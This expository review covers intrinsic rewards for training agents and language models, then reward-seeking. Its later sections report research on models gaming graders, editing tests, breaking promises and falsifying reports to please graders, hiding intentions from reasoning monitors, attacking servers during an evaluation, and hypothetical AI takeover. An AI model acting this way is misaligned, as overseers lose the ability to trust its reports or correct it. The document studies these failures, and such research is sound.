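Here p(y) is the probability of the label before any observation, such as 1/10 for a digit. With a perfect discriminator, the average of this reward is the mutual information between the label and the agent's experience. The logarithm distorts the errors of an imperfect discriminator. Suppose a perfect discriminator would give the right label a probability of 0.1, and the current one gives 0.05 or 0.15 equally often. These errors average to zero, but the errors in the logarithm are −0.69 and +0.41, which average −0.14. If the true probability were 0.8 and the errors were the same size, the average would be only −0.002. The distortion is therefore greatest when the discriminator has little information, as at the start of training or when there are many possible labels.

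Li and colleagues removed the logarithm and set negative values to zero:

r = max(q(y | τ) − p(y), 0)

The cut-off reflects an assumption that real observations should rarely make the right label seem less likely than it would without them. It also brings back some bias. If the prior and the true probability are both 0.1 and the discriminator outputs 0.05 and 0.15 equally often, the reward averages 0.025 when it should be zero.

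They compared this reward with a clipped version of the logarithmic one and with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Agents using the new reward learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy, both at recognising digits and in a task where a simulated robot walked around a table to count partly hidden objects. Its advantage was largest in a task with 128 skills to tell apart, as the argument about small probabilities predicts, and there it nearly matched a more complicated method that trains several discriminators. When the agents used the finished discriminator, all three rewards did about equally well, so the improvement seems to come from handling noise better.

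In all these tasks, the discriminator learns from right answers, which come from a person's label for the digit or the program's record of which skill number it gave the agent. Its judgements therefore improve, unlike those of the child-like agent in *Value Internalization*, whose model received no corrections after its caregiver left. Researchers have since tried giving language models rewards that are never corrected against right answers.

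### Confidence and agreement

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve problems. The text so far is the state, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The model writes several responses to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The model then becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored above average.

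This requires known answers, or tests in the case of computer programs. *Reinforcement learning from internal feedback* replaces them with a score that the model's own outputs provide. (The phrase "its own critic" sometimes means something else. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, use the model's internal activity to predict its average reward, while the reward itself still comes from outside.)

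Intuitor, a method that Xuandong Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses self-certainty as its only reward. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability p(v) to every token v in its vocabulary V. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from uniform:

C = −(1/|V|) Σ log(|V| × p(v))

The reward for a response is the average of C over its tokens. With a vocabulary of three tokens and natural logarithms, some values are:

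| Probabilities of the three tokens | Self-certainty |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.98 |

The third row scores higher than the second, even though the model in the third row is evenly split between two tokens. Every token counts equally in the sum, so ruling one out raises the score a lot. The formula does not depend on whether the response is correct. The score is nearly the opposite of a curiosity reward based on prediction error.

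The main alternative is to reward agreement. TTRL, which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, treats the most common final answer as if it were correct. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, use a graded version:

r = (responses with the same answer) / (responses with a readable answer)

If seven responses give the answers 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 9, TTRL gives a reward of 1 to each response with 12 and 0 to the others. The graded version gives 4/7 for 12, 2/7 for 15 and 1/7 for 9. Agreement often indicates correctness, since there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. But if most responses share a mistake, the model learns it. Both versions also need answers that a program can compare, while self-certainty works for any text.

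### Early gains

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on mathematics problems with each kind of reward and averaged accuracy over 12 tests of mathematics and science. The last column shows their own method, described below.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | TTRL | Correct answers | Selective feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
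| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 27.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 43.8% | 45.3% |

Intuitor helped both Qwen models considerably but barely helped Llama. TTRL came within about half a point of training on correct answers in all three models. A model can gain ten points without being given any correct answers.

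But the scores for the first three methods come from the point in training where each did best on validation problems, and finding that point required correct answers. Without those answers, a developer would not know when to stop training, and training too long with Intuitor can severely hurt performance.

### Rising confidence, falling accuracy

On Qwen3-1.7B, Intuitor reached 73.4% accuracy on the validation problems after 30 training steps. By step 80, average self-certainty had risen from 55.0 to 61.5 and accuracy had fallen to zero. Llama's accuracy also fell to zero as its confidence rose. The speed of the decline varies, however. In another comparison by Lu and colleagues, Intuitor's accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%.

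In one of their examples, a problem required the proper divisors of 284. The overtrained model worked out that 284 ÷ 2 = 142 but left 142 off its list. It checked the list repeatedly without noticing the omission, and its self-certainty was higher than that of a correct response from earlier in training.

Joarder and colleagues saw a more extreme failure in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100 and became templates that hardly depended on the question. A fixed template is easy for the model to predict, so it gets high self-certainty. Larger models also failed. By step 120, the 7-billion-parameter version could not solve any problem on two mathematics tests, even with 8 or 16 attempts at each.

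Lu and colleagues constructed a small example to show how one reward can first help and then ruin a model. Suppose a model can begin its answer in three ways. Opening B is the most common and is wrong, C is correct, and W is rare and also wrong. The model is more confident in what follows C than in what follows B, and most confident after W. Training on self-certainty moves probability toward the more confident openings, with θ measuring how far training has gone:

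| θ | B (wrong) | C (correct) | W (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | under 1% | 11% | 88% |

The early gain is real, since the model moves from a wrong answer to a correct one it already gave some of the time. The same pressure then moves it on to a mistake it makes with even more confidence. A real model is far more complicated, so the example proves only that this can happen, but it explains why a reward that works early may not keep working.

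Agreement fails in a different way, because a model can get perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every question. When Joarder and colleagues used agreement as the only reward, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 71.8% to zero between training steps 120 and 140. Responses became longer and more random, but their final answers converged on a single answer.

### Combining the two rewards

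Joarder and colleagues combined the two rewards because one doesn't measure the answer and the other doesn't measure the reasoning. The two scores have different scales, so they normalised each within its group of responses before averaging them. They also added a restriction called KL-Cov, which penalises large changes in the probabilities of the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of randomness in training. Certain tokens account for most of this loss, typically those that were already likely and that appear in well-rewarded responses.

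On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the GSM8K results were:

| Reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| Self-certainty | 72.9% | 0% |
| Agreement | 75.0% | 0% |
| Both | 73.2% | 1.1% |
| Both, with KL-Cov | 73.0% | 64.9% |

Training lasted 340 steps, or 280 for agreement alone. The best scores hardly differ, so the combination mainly affects how long the gains last. Without KL-Cov, the combination held up until about step 240 and then collapsed. KL-Cov was not enough by itself either, since Intuitor with KL-Cov still fell below 1%.

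Joarder and colleagues argue that each reward constrains what the other leaves open. This is only partly true, because a model that answered "7" to every question with complete confidence would get the highest possible score on both. Combining the rewards makes this outcome harder to reach but doesn't rule it out, which fits the delay they observed.

With KL-Cov, the larger models did better. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 finished at 80.1%, compared with 85.3% when trained with correct answers. The 7-billion version finished at 91.5%, compared with 91.7%, though its training lasted only 240 steps. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

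The type of question may matter too. The model trained on both rewards without KL-Cov kept 64% of its best score on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, after it had lost almost all of its score on GSM8K. Joarder and colleagues attribute this to the limited choice of answers. But the MMLU-Pro prompts also included five worked examples, which may have kept the model from reverting to its template.

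### Choosing which responses to learn from

Lu and colleagues kept self-certainty as the only signal but changed how the model learns from it. Their method works as follows:

1. Discard responses shorter than 550 tokens.
2. Sort the tokens in each remaining response from most to least certain, and average their self-certainty in ten bands across this ranking.
3. Count a response as beating another if it scores higher in at least eight bands.
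4. Give a reward of 1 to responses that beat at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.
5. Skip the problem if every response gets the same reward.

A few extremely confident passages can therefore no longer make up for uncertainty elsewhere. On all three models, this method had higher average accuracy at the end of training than Intuitor had at its best point. The responses it kept were 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the full set, although the method was never given the correct answers.

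Simpler changes did not have this effect. Intuitor's accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B fell from 72.7% to 15.1% when Lu and colleagues discarded 40% of responses at random, and from 75.9% to 6.1% when they rewarded only the two most confident responses in each group.

The 550-token minimum is a reason for some caution, because it directly excludes templates of 100 tokens. When Lu and colleagues added only this rule to Intuitor, it finished at 65.2%, compared with 72.7% for the full method. But ordinary Intuitor did not collapse completely in this comparison, finishing at 62.7%, so the result does not show whether a length rule would prevent a complete collapse. Their training on mathematics problems also lasted only 115 steps, which may be too few to reveal a collapse. The combined reward without KL-Cov still looked healthy after 200 steps, though with larger batches, and collapsed later.

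On both Qwen models, selective feedback did better than correct answers. This is surprising, since correct answers contain information that self-certainty lacks. All the methods used much the same training settings, so the result might change with settings tuned for each one.

### Code

Agreement is hard to use as a reward for computer programs, because two programs can do the same thing and look different. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, therefore tested four rewards for confidence, including self-certainty. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which they evaluated on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

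The best of the four reached 16.6% after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps for a model whose reward came from running its programs on test cases. Self-certainty peaked at 15.2% and fell to 9.3% by step 200. In the main experiment, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer. In some other runs, they grew to the limit of roughly 8,000 tokens, with almost no randomness left.

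Training on self-certainty also made the model's confidence a worse guide to correctness. After training with test cases, the model was noticeably more confident in its correct programs than in its incorrect ones. Self-certainty training raised its confidence in both and narrowed the gap, so the reward became less informative.

Jin and colleagues then tested whether training on confidence could at least prepare a model for training with test cases. A model trained for 50 steps on self-certainty and then 40 with test cases scored 15.1%, about the same as a model trained with test cases from the start. When the self-certainty training lasted 105 steps, the same 40 steps with test cases raised the score only to 12.0%. A short period of self-certainty training could therefore replace some of the early training with test cases, but it did not make the final model better.

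They repeated the comparison with other models and, in two cases, added a reward chosen at random:

| Model | Test cases | Best reward for confidence | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, longer responses | 18.5% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 41.5% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.1% | 17.1% | 15.5% |

In two of the three models, rewarding confidence helped about as much as a reward tied to no particular behavior. In the third, Qwen3-4B, rewarding self-certainty worked clearly better than a reward based on test cases, and it stayed ahead until training ended at step 105. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, the two rewards did equally well. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough capacity for confidence to be a good reward, but capacity alone can't explain why a 4-billion-parameter model benefited and a 7-billion-parameter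 one did not. The models also had different earlier training, which may matter more.

### New knowledge or sharper habits

These rewards give a model no new information apart from the questions themselves. This suggests that training only sharpens the model, meaning that it more often gives answers it already gave some of the time. Jin and colleagues describe rewards for confidence this way.

In tests that required the final answer in a box, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 1.7% on GSM8K before training and 72.9% after 40 steps of training on self-certainty. Such a large early gain also suggests that the model could already solve many of the problems and learned to present its answers in the required way. It is unlikely to have learned school arithmetic in 40 steps from its own confidence alone.

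Giving a model several attempts at each problem also helps show whether training only sharpens it. If so, the model should improve most on a single attempt, and the range of problems it can solve in many attempts should grow little or even shrink. Joarder and colleagues found signs of this in the 7-billion-parameter model trained with their full method. On competition mathematics, its average accuracy on one attempt was highest at the last step, step 240. The share of problems it could solve within 16 attempts peaked at 90.2% at step 40 and fell to 88.2% by the end. The model trained on correct answers showed a similar small decline, so sharpening is not unique to internal rewards.

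Lu and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. They trained two models with selective feedback on the questions from seven tests, without the answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on one attempt rose by 13.2 percentage points, and the share of problems it solved within eight attempts rose by 4.8 points. The share solved within eight attempts improved on every test for both models. On TheoremQA, a test of university-level problems, it rose from 37.9% to 47.0%.

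This rules out the idea that the models only became more consistent on problems they could already solve in eight attempts, but it doesn't show that they learned to solve problems that had been out of reach. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight. If sharpening raises the 5% to 20%, that chance rises to 83%, even though the model has only become more likely to use a method it already had.

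The results for Qwen3-4B are also compatible with sharpening, because a reward can bring out a model's existing ability better than test cases do without adding new ability. On balance, the evidence favours sharpening, at least for models with up to 7 billion parameters. To test whether self-scoring can do more, researchers could collect problems that a model fails in a thousand attempts, train it without answers on similar problems, and check whether it then solves any that the original model still fails in another thousand attempts.

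## Whether a designed reward produces the intended motivation

A designer usually cares about why an agent does something as well as what it does. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The robot might come to want a tidy room, full cans, the trainer's approval or the reward itself. All of these motives could produce the same behaviour in training, but they would produce different behaviour if the robot could press the button itself. Sorg had already separated the designer's goals from the agent's reward, and the agent may end up pursuing something different from both.

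### Reward as reinforcement

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will probably not have reward as their main goal. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In his view, most people in the field treat reward as a statement of how good an outcome is. He thinks reward changes the agent's neural network, making the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations.

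Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as that the shop is nearby or that the friends are good company. If none of those thoughts was about reward, there is no thought about reward to strengthen. Turner accepts that people can learn to seek reward this way, since someone who went in thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" would become slightly more of a reward-seeker.

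In 2023 he added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent does not plan with a model of its environment. The simplest of these, REINFORCE, updates the policy's parameters θ after each action:

θ ← θ + α × reward × ∇ log π(a | s)

The reward multiplies a term that depends on the action the agent actually took. Suppose the robot presses the button with probability 0.001 and otherwise puts a piece of trash in the can. Trash earns 1 and a press earns 10. If θ is the log-odds of pressing and α is 0.1, the updates are:

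| What the robot does | Change in θ | Probability of a press afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bins one piece of trash | −0.0001 | 0.1% |
| Bins 1,000 pieces in a row | −0.095 | 0.09% |
| Presses the button once | +0.999 | 0.27% |

On average, the rule makes the robot more likely to press the button, because a press earns ten times as much. But this average effect comes entirely from actual presses, and a robot that never presses the button slowly becomes less likely to do so.

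Some theorems guarantee that learning ends with the policy that earns the most reward, but they require the agent to keep trying everything. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would become addicted to a drug on the other side of the world if it were rewarding enough. A robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so he expects real agents to explore much less.

He also expects a capable agent to protect the goals it already has. A robot that cares about trash and understands the button would foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons instead and leave the trash on the floor, so it should not press the button.

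A common objection is that training selects agents for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for wanting red objects as for wanting reward.

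Turner left some cases open. If an agent trains on many unrelated tasks, thoughts about reward might be useful in all of them, while each task only occasionally strengthens the habits specific to it. He also had not worked out what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Both conditions now apply to the language models trained with reinforcement learning.

### What readers disputed

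Several readers of the essay accepted its account of the update but disagreed about what the update would strengthen. One argued that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world does better by choosing the actions it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first approach. The two approaches score equally only if reward matches task completion perfectly in practice. This argument seems right. If the trainer sometimes rewards a robot for sweeping trash under a rug, each such mistake favours wanting reward over wanting a tidy room. Limited exploration doesn't prevent this, because the robot can come across such mistakes during its ordinary work.

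Another reader imagined an agent that receives its reward as a visible number. A curious agent might notice that the number depends on its behaviour and consider trying to increase it. If it tried and succeeded, training would strengthen its tendency to try. Others replied that training cannot strengthen a thought the agent never has, and that thinking about reward adds little if simple habits already earn it. The first side answered that one occurrence may be enough to get an agent hooked, and that this sometimes happens to people, as drug addiction shows.

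The disagreement then depends on whether the agent thinks about reward early enough, and whether doing so leads to more reward. A network that starts from random weights has no concept of a trainer, but a language model has been trained on text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it can think about reward from the start. One commenter preferred the weaker claim that agents will not *necessarily* try to maximise reward, which the trash example does support.

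### The steered brain

Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, approached the same problem through the human brain. He calls the brain a steered optimizer, a system with two layers. One layer, which he identifies with the neocortex, learns about the world, makes plans and acts. The other, the steering layer, is in older parts of the brain and watches and sends rewards. When someone tries a delicious new food, the steering layer installs a new goal, and the person may then plan a trip to a distant shop to get more.

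Programmers could build a machine this way by writing the learning algorithm themselves and steering it with rewards. They couldn't write in the goal directly, because a machine that learns everything from experience starts without any concept of, say, a paperclip. Byrnes contrasts this with a mesa-optimizer, a planning algorithm that evolution or gradient descent finds and that may have a goal of its own. By default, the designer doesn't know the system's goals in either case.

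An agent that understands how its rewards steer it can avoid being steered. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses a drug for fear of becoming addicted. If an alien had designed the brain so that people would take the drug, this person would have frustrated the alien's plan. Some people go further and change their own reward function by taking disulfiram, which makes alcohol unpleasant. We approve because we sympathise with the person, but a programmer whose agent edited its own rewards would have lost one way to control it.

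In Byrnes's explanation, people use their learned values to choose between plans, and the reward function can correct a value only after they have acted. De Font-Reaulx's account, in which a person can discount a misleading reward signal as evidence, also fits the refusal. When de Font-Reaulx suggested this interpretation, Byrnes replied that neither it nor the view that people ultimately want the signal matches well with how people feel about their innate drives.

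Byrnes and Turner agree that people usually don't have reward as their main goal. But Byrnes considers an agent that plans and keeps learning, and training continually pulls this agent's values toward its reward function. If that function has errors, further training can make the agent better at exploiting them.

### Designing rewards for decent agents

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) calls for a research field devoted to finding reward functions that do not produce ruthless agents. His main reason for optimism is human social instincts. He argues that people have an innate reward function and many of them care about others, so at least one suitable function exists. He does not yet know the general principle that makes this function work, but offers several overlapping ideas.

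Byrnes calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, as most rewards in reinforcement learning do. A behaviourist penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. An AI that sometimes lied successfully would learn that it can benefit from lying, and Byrnes expects it eventually to hide its intentions until it had a chance to seize power. He thinks human social rewards depend partly on a person's thoughts, so someone can feel guilty about a lie that nobody discovers. Curiosity is one of the few established rewards in machine learning that depend on the agent's internals.

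Byrnes also distinguishes two ways for training to go wrong. In outer misalignment, the reward function scores a bad action highly, as when a program gets full marks by replacing its tests. In inner misalignment, the reward function would score the action correctly, but the agent's learned values do not. Correcting the agent afterwards may be too late if it has already copied itself out of the laboratory. Byrnes thinks this distinction becomes less useful once rewards depend on thoughts.

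Another idea is to give an agent desires about how it acts as well as about results. In Byrnes's example, an AI scores each plan on how many paperclips there will eventually be and on whether humans remain in control throughout. If it cared only about who ended up in control, it could take over now and hand power back later. Pride may work like this in people, who enjoy acting in ways their friends would admire even when nobody is there. Byrnes accepts that powerful AI will also have preferences about the distant future, so the two kinds of desire have to be combined. A weighted average would be fragile, because enough expected paperclips could outweigh a low score on human control.

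Byrnes proposes that rewards spread to new situations because the brain has a learned predictor that feeds into the reward itself. The genome can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one that has crawled behind the sofa. If only the value function generalised, a person who closed their eyes would get no further penalty and would soon learn that closing their eyes made the spider harmless. With the learned predictor, the thought of the hidden spider would bring a real penalty, so the fear would last.

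He explains compassion for absent people in a similar way. He imagines that a supernatural being will give his spouse a bubble tea if he destroys a planet of peaceful aliens whom he can never meet. He would refuse, although no one would ever know. He suggests that the brain's model of other people's suffering learns only while people are present. When they are absent, the model still produces rewards and penalties, but it doesn't update, so compassion isn't unlearned.

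### Objections to these principles

The agent in *Value Internalization* kept rewarding itself after its caregiver left. It is a small working example of this last mechanism and of its main risk, which is that nothing corrects a faulty model. Byrnes recognises that, in general, an agent that keeps learning may exploit errors in its reward function, while one that stops may be stuck with whatever it learned early on. He considers stopping all learning after a fixed time too crude.

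Making the reward depend on an agent's thoughts has its own risks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Bowen Baker and colleagues monitored the written reasoning of language models. Their monitor caught far more cheating than one that looked only at actions, but training against it taught the models to hide their intentions. Training too long on self-certainty, another reward that depends on an agent's internals, caused models to collapse. So it matters which internal states the reward depends on, and how easily the agent can change them without changing its behaviour.

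Human instincts are also weaker evidence than the phrase "existence proof" implies. Many people are kind, but some are ruthless, and even kind people live among people of roughly equal power who can punish them. An AI with the same instincts might have no equals who could punish it. The proposed brain mechanism is still a hypothesis.

One reader suggested using simulations to search for good reward functions, much as Singh and colleagues had done. Byrnes replied that searching is useless if every function in the search space produces a dangerous agent. Even with a better search space, the test environment would differ from the real world, so an agent might, for example, learn compassion toward other AIs but not toward people. The searches described earlier also score agents on their behaviour, so they could not distinguish an honest agent from one that cheats only when it can't be caught.

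Another reader proposed making AIs averse to risk, so that their values would matter less. An AI's utility would be u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw), where w is its wealth and a sets how cautious it is. With a = 1, one unit of wealth is worth 0.63 and unlimited wealth is worth 1. An AI offered one unit for certain would therefore reject a takeover with less than a 63% chance of success, even if failure carried no other penalty. This is useful if the AI really has such a utility function. Training would tie the AI's payments to its reward, so that its utility rises whenever its reward does. The reader claimed that this makes reward hacking impossible, but if the reward function is wrong, the AI can also raise its utility by cheating.

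### Human reward as the thing to promote

Byrnes wants to use human rewards as a model for designing machines. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021) asks whether AI should promote what human reward functions reward. People value things in several ways, including through their desires and considered preferences, so anyone who wants AI to promote human values has to say which of these they mean.

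Butlin suggests that people's innate rewards include social contact and progress in learning. If so, AI that targets these rewards might help people live well. But he considers this very uncertain, because psychologists have not settled what people find innately rewarding.

In Byrnes's example, a person's reward function would score a drug highly, but the person wants to avoid it and may take medicine to make it less rewarding. An AI that promoted human reward would have a reason to supply the drug and discourage the medicine. One could exclude such cases by counting only rewards that the person endorses on reflection, but then the target would no longer be the reward function itself. This suggests that human reward is better used as evidence of what is good for people than as the AI's target.

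### Cheating and wanting reward

Recent experiments with language models can test some of these predictions, although cheating alone doesn't reveal a model's motive. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave models small grid puzzles in text form. Some puzzles had two scores, an observed one that served as the reward and a hidden one that measured what the designer wanted. The prompts did not explain the goals or the scoring.

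In one puzzle, a shortcut carries a penalty of 30 points. The hidden score always includes the penalty, but the observed score includes it only when a supervisor is present, about half the time. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed score and 13.4 on the hidden one. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, whereas an agent that wanted the observed score would have taken the longer route when supervised. The models' average gaps between the two scores ranged from 13.5 to 17.1 points, and an agent that always took the shortcut would show an average gap of 15. Çağatan and Zhao describe gaps like this as reward hacking, but the results fit models that did not know about the penalty or did not respond to it.

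In a boat race, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth between two squares to collect the same small reward. The loop was also a poor way to earn reward, scoring 9.4 on the observed measure against 24.1 for a model that completed laps. Good behaviour could also be misleading. One model scored very well on a test of whether it would accept being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an object to collect.

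Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed score, which rose while the hidden score did not improve. They think the models were competent enough to find a strategy that earned some reward, and settled on it before discovering a safer one. Limited exploration, which Turner relies on to keep an agent away from the reward button, here prevented the models from finding the behaviour the designer wanted.

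Khursheed and colleagues tested whether teaching a model good values first would keep it from learning to cheat. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. They used invented documents about the rules, examples of following them, and reinforcement learning with a second model as judge. They then trained the model on programming tasks where cheating could earn reward, and evaluated it on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating.

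Without the constitution, the rate of cheating on one set of these programming tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it did not reduce the cheating. On a set of written tasks unlike the programming ones, these models still cheated less than the original model did after the same training, so some of their training on the constitution lasted. However, automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating on the programming tasks.

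This counts against relying on an agent to protect its existing goals, at least in models like this one. The model had learned a rule against cheating, but it did not avoid the behaviour that would weaken the rule. Turner could reply that a small model may not foresee how training will change it, or that the constitution produced a habit of speaking rather than a goal. Under either explanation, designers would still have no way to tell in advance when a model's values are strong enough to last.

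### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An experimenter can test whether a model seeks reward by changing its beliefs about what earns reward and seeing whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

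They could not simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because capable models often recognise this as a test. They instead trained each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. For one copy of a model, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of Python code and users who prefer the opposite style. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the measure is:

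R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(users prefer f, grader prefers the opposite)

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. The documents had to include both parties because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four tests.

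They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that developed its abilities without safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little, so the shift toward the grader was not simply due to later snapshots absorbing documents better.

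In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For the early snapshot, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first condition, and for the late one they were about 68 times as high. A test of falsifying reports showed a similar pattern. If someone had evaluated only the late model that believed the grader rewarded honesty, it would have looked fairly trustworthy.

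Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something more general than how to edit tests.

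Evidence from other models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that agents that had attacked another company's servers during an evaluation were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

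These results fit Turner's account of how reward works but weaken his prediction about which motives it produces. If a language model can already think about graders, and doing so helps on many tasks, training can strengthen that way of thinking. His essay had left open what would happen with pretrained models and with training on many tasks. For models trained in this way, the results favor the readers who expected reward-seeking to be reinforced.

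The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the method extensively to get reliable results, so if a new model showed no gap, it would be hard to tell whether the model was not seeking reward or the method had failed.

Their definition is also broader than Turner's. A model could please its grader because it wants approval for its own sake, because it wants to avoid retraining that would change some other goal, or because it has learned to look for the grader's preferences out of habit, with no lasting goal. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. One way to separate them is to give copies of a model documents saying that a grader still scores its answers but that nobody will ever use the scores for training. A model that was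 only protecting another goal should stop following the grader, while one that wanted approval for its own sake should continue.
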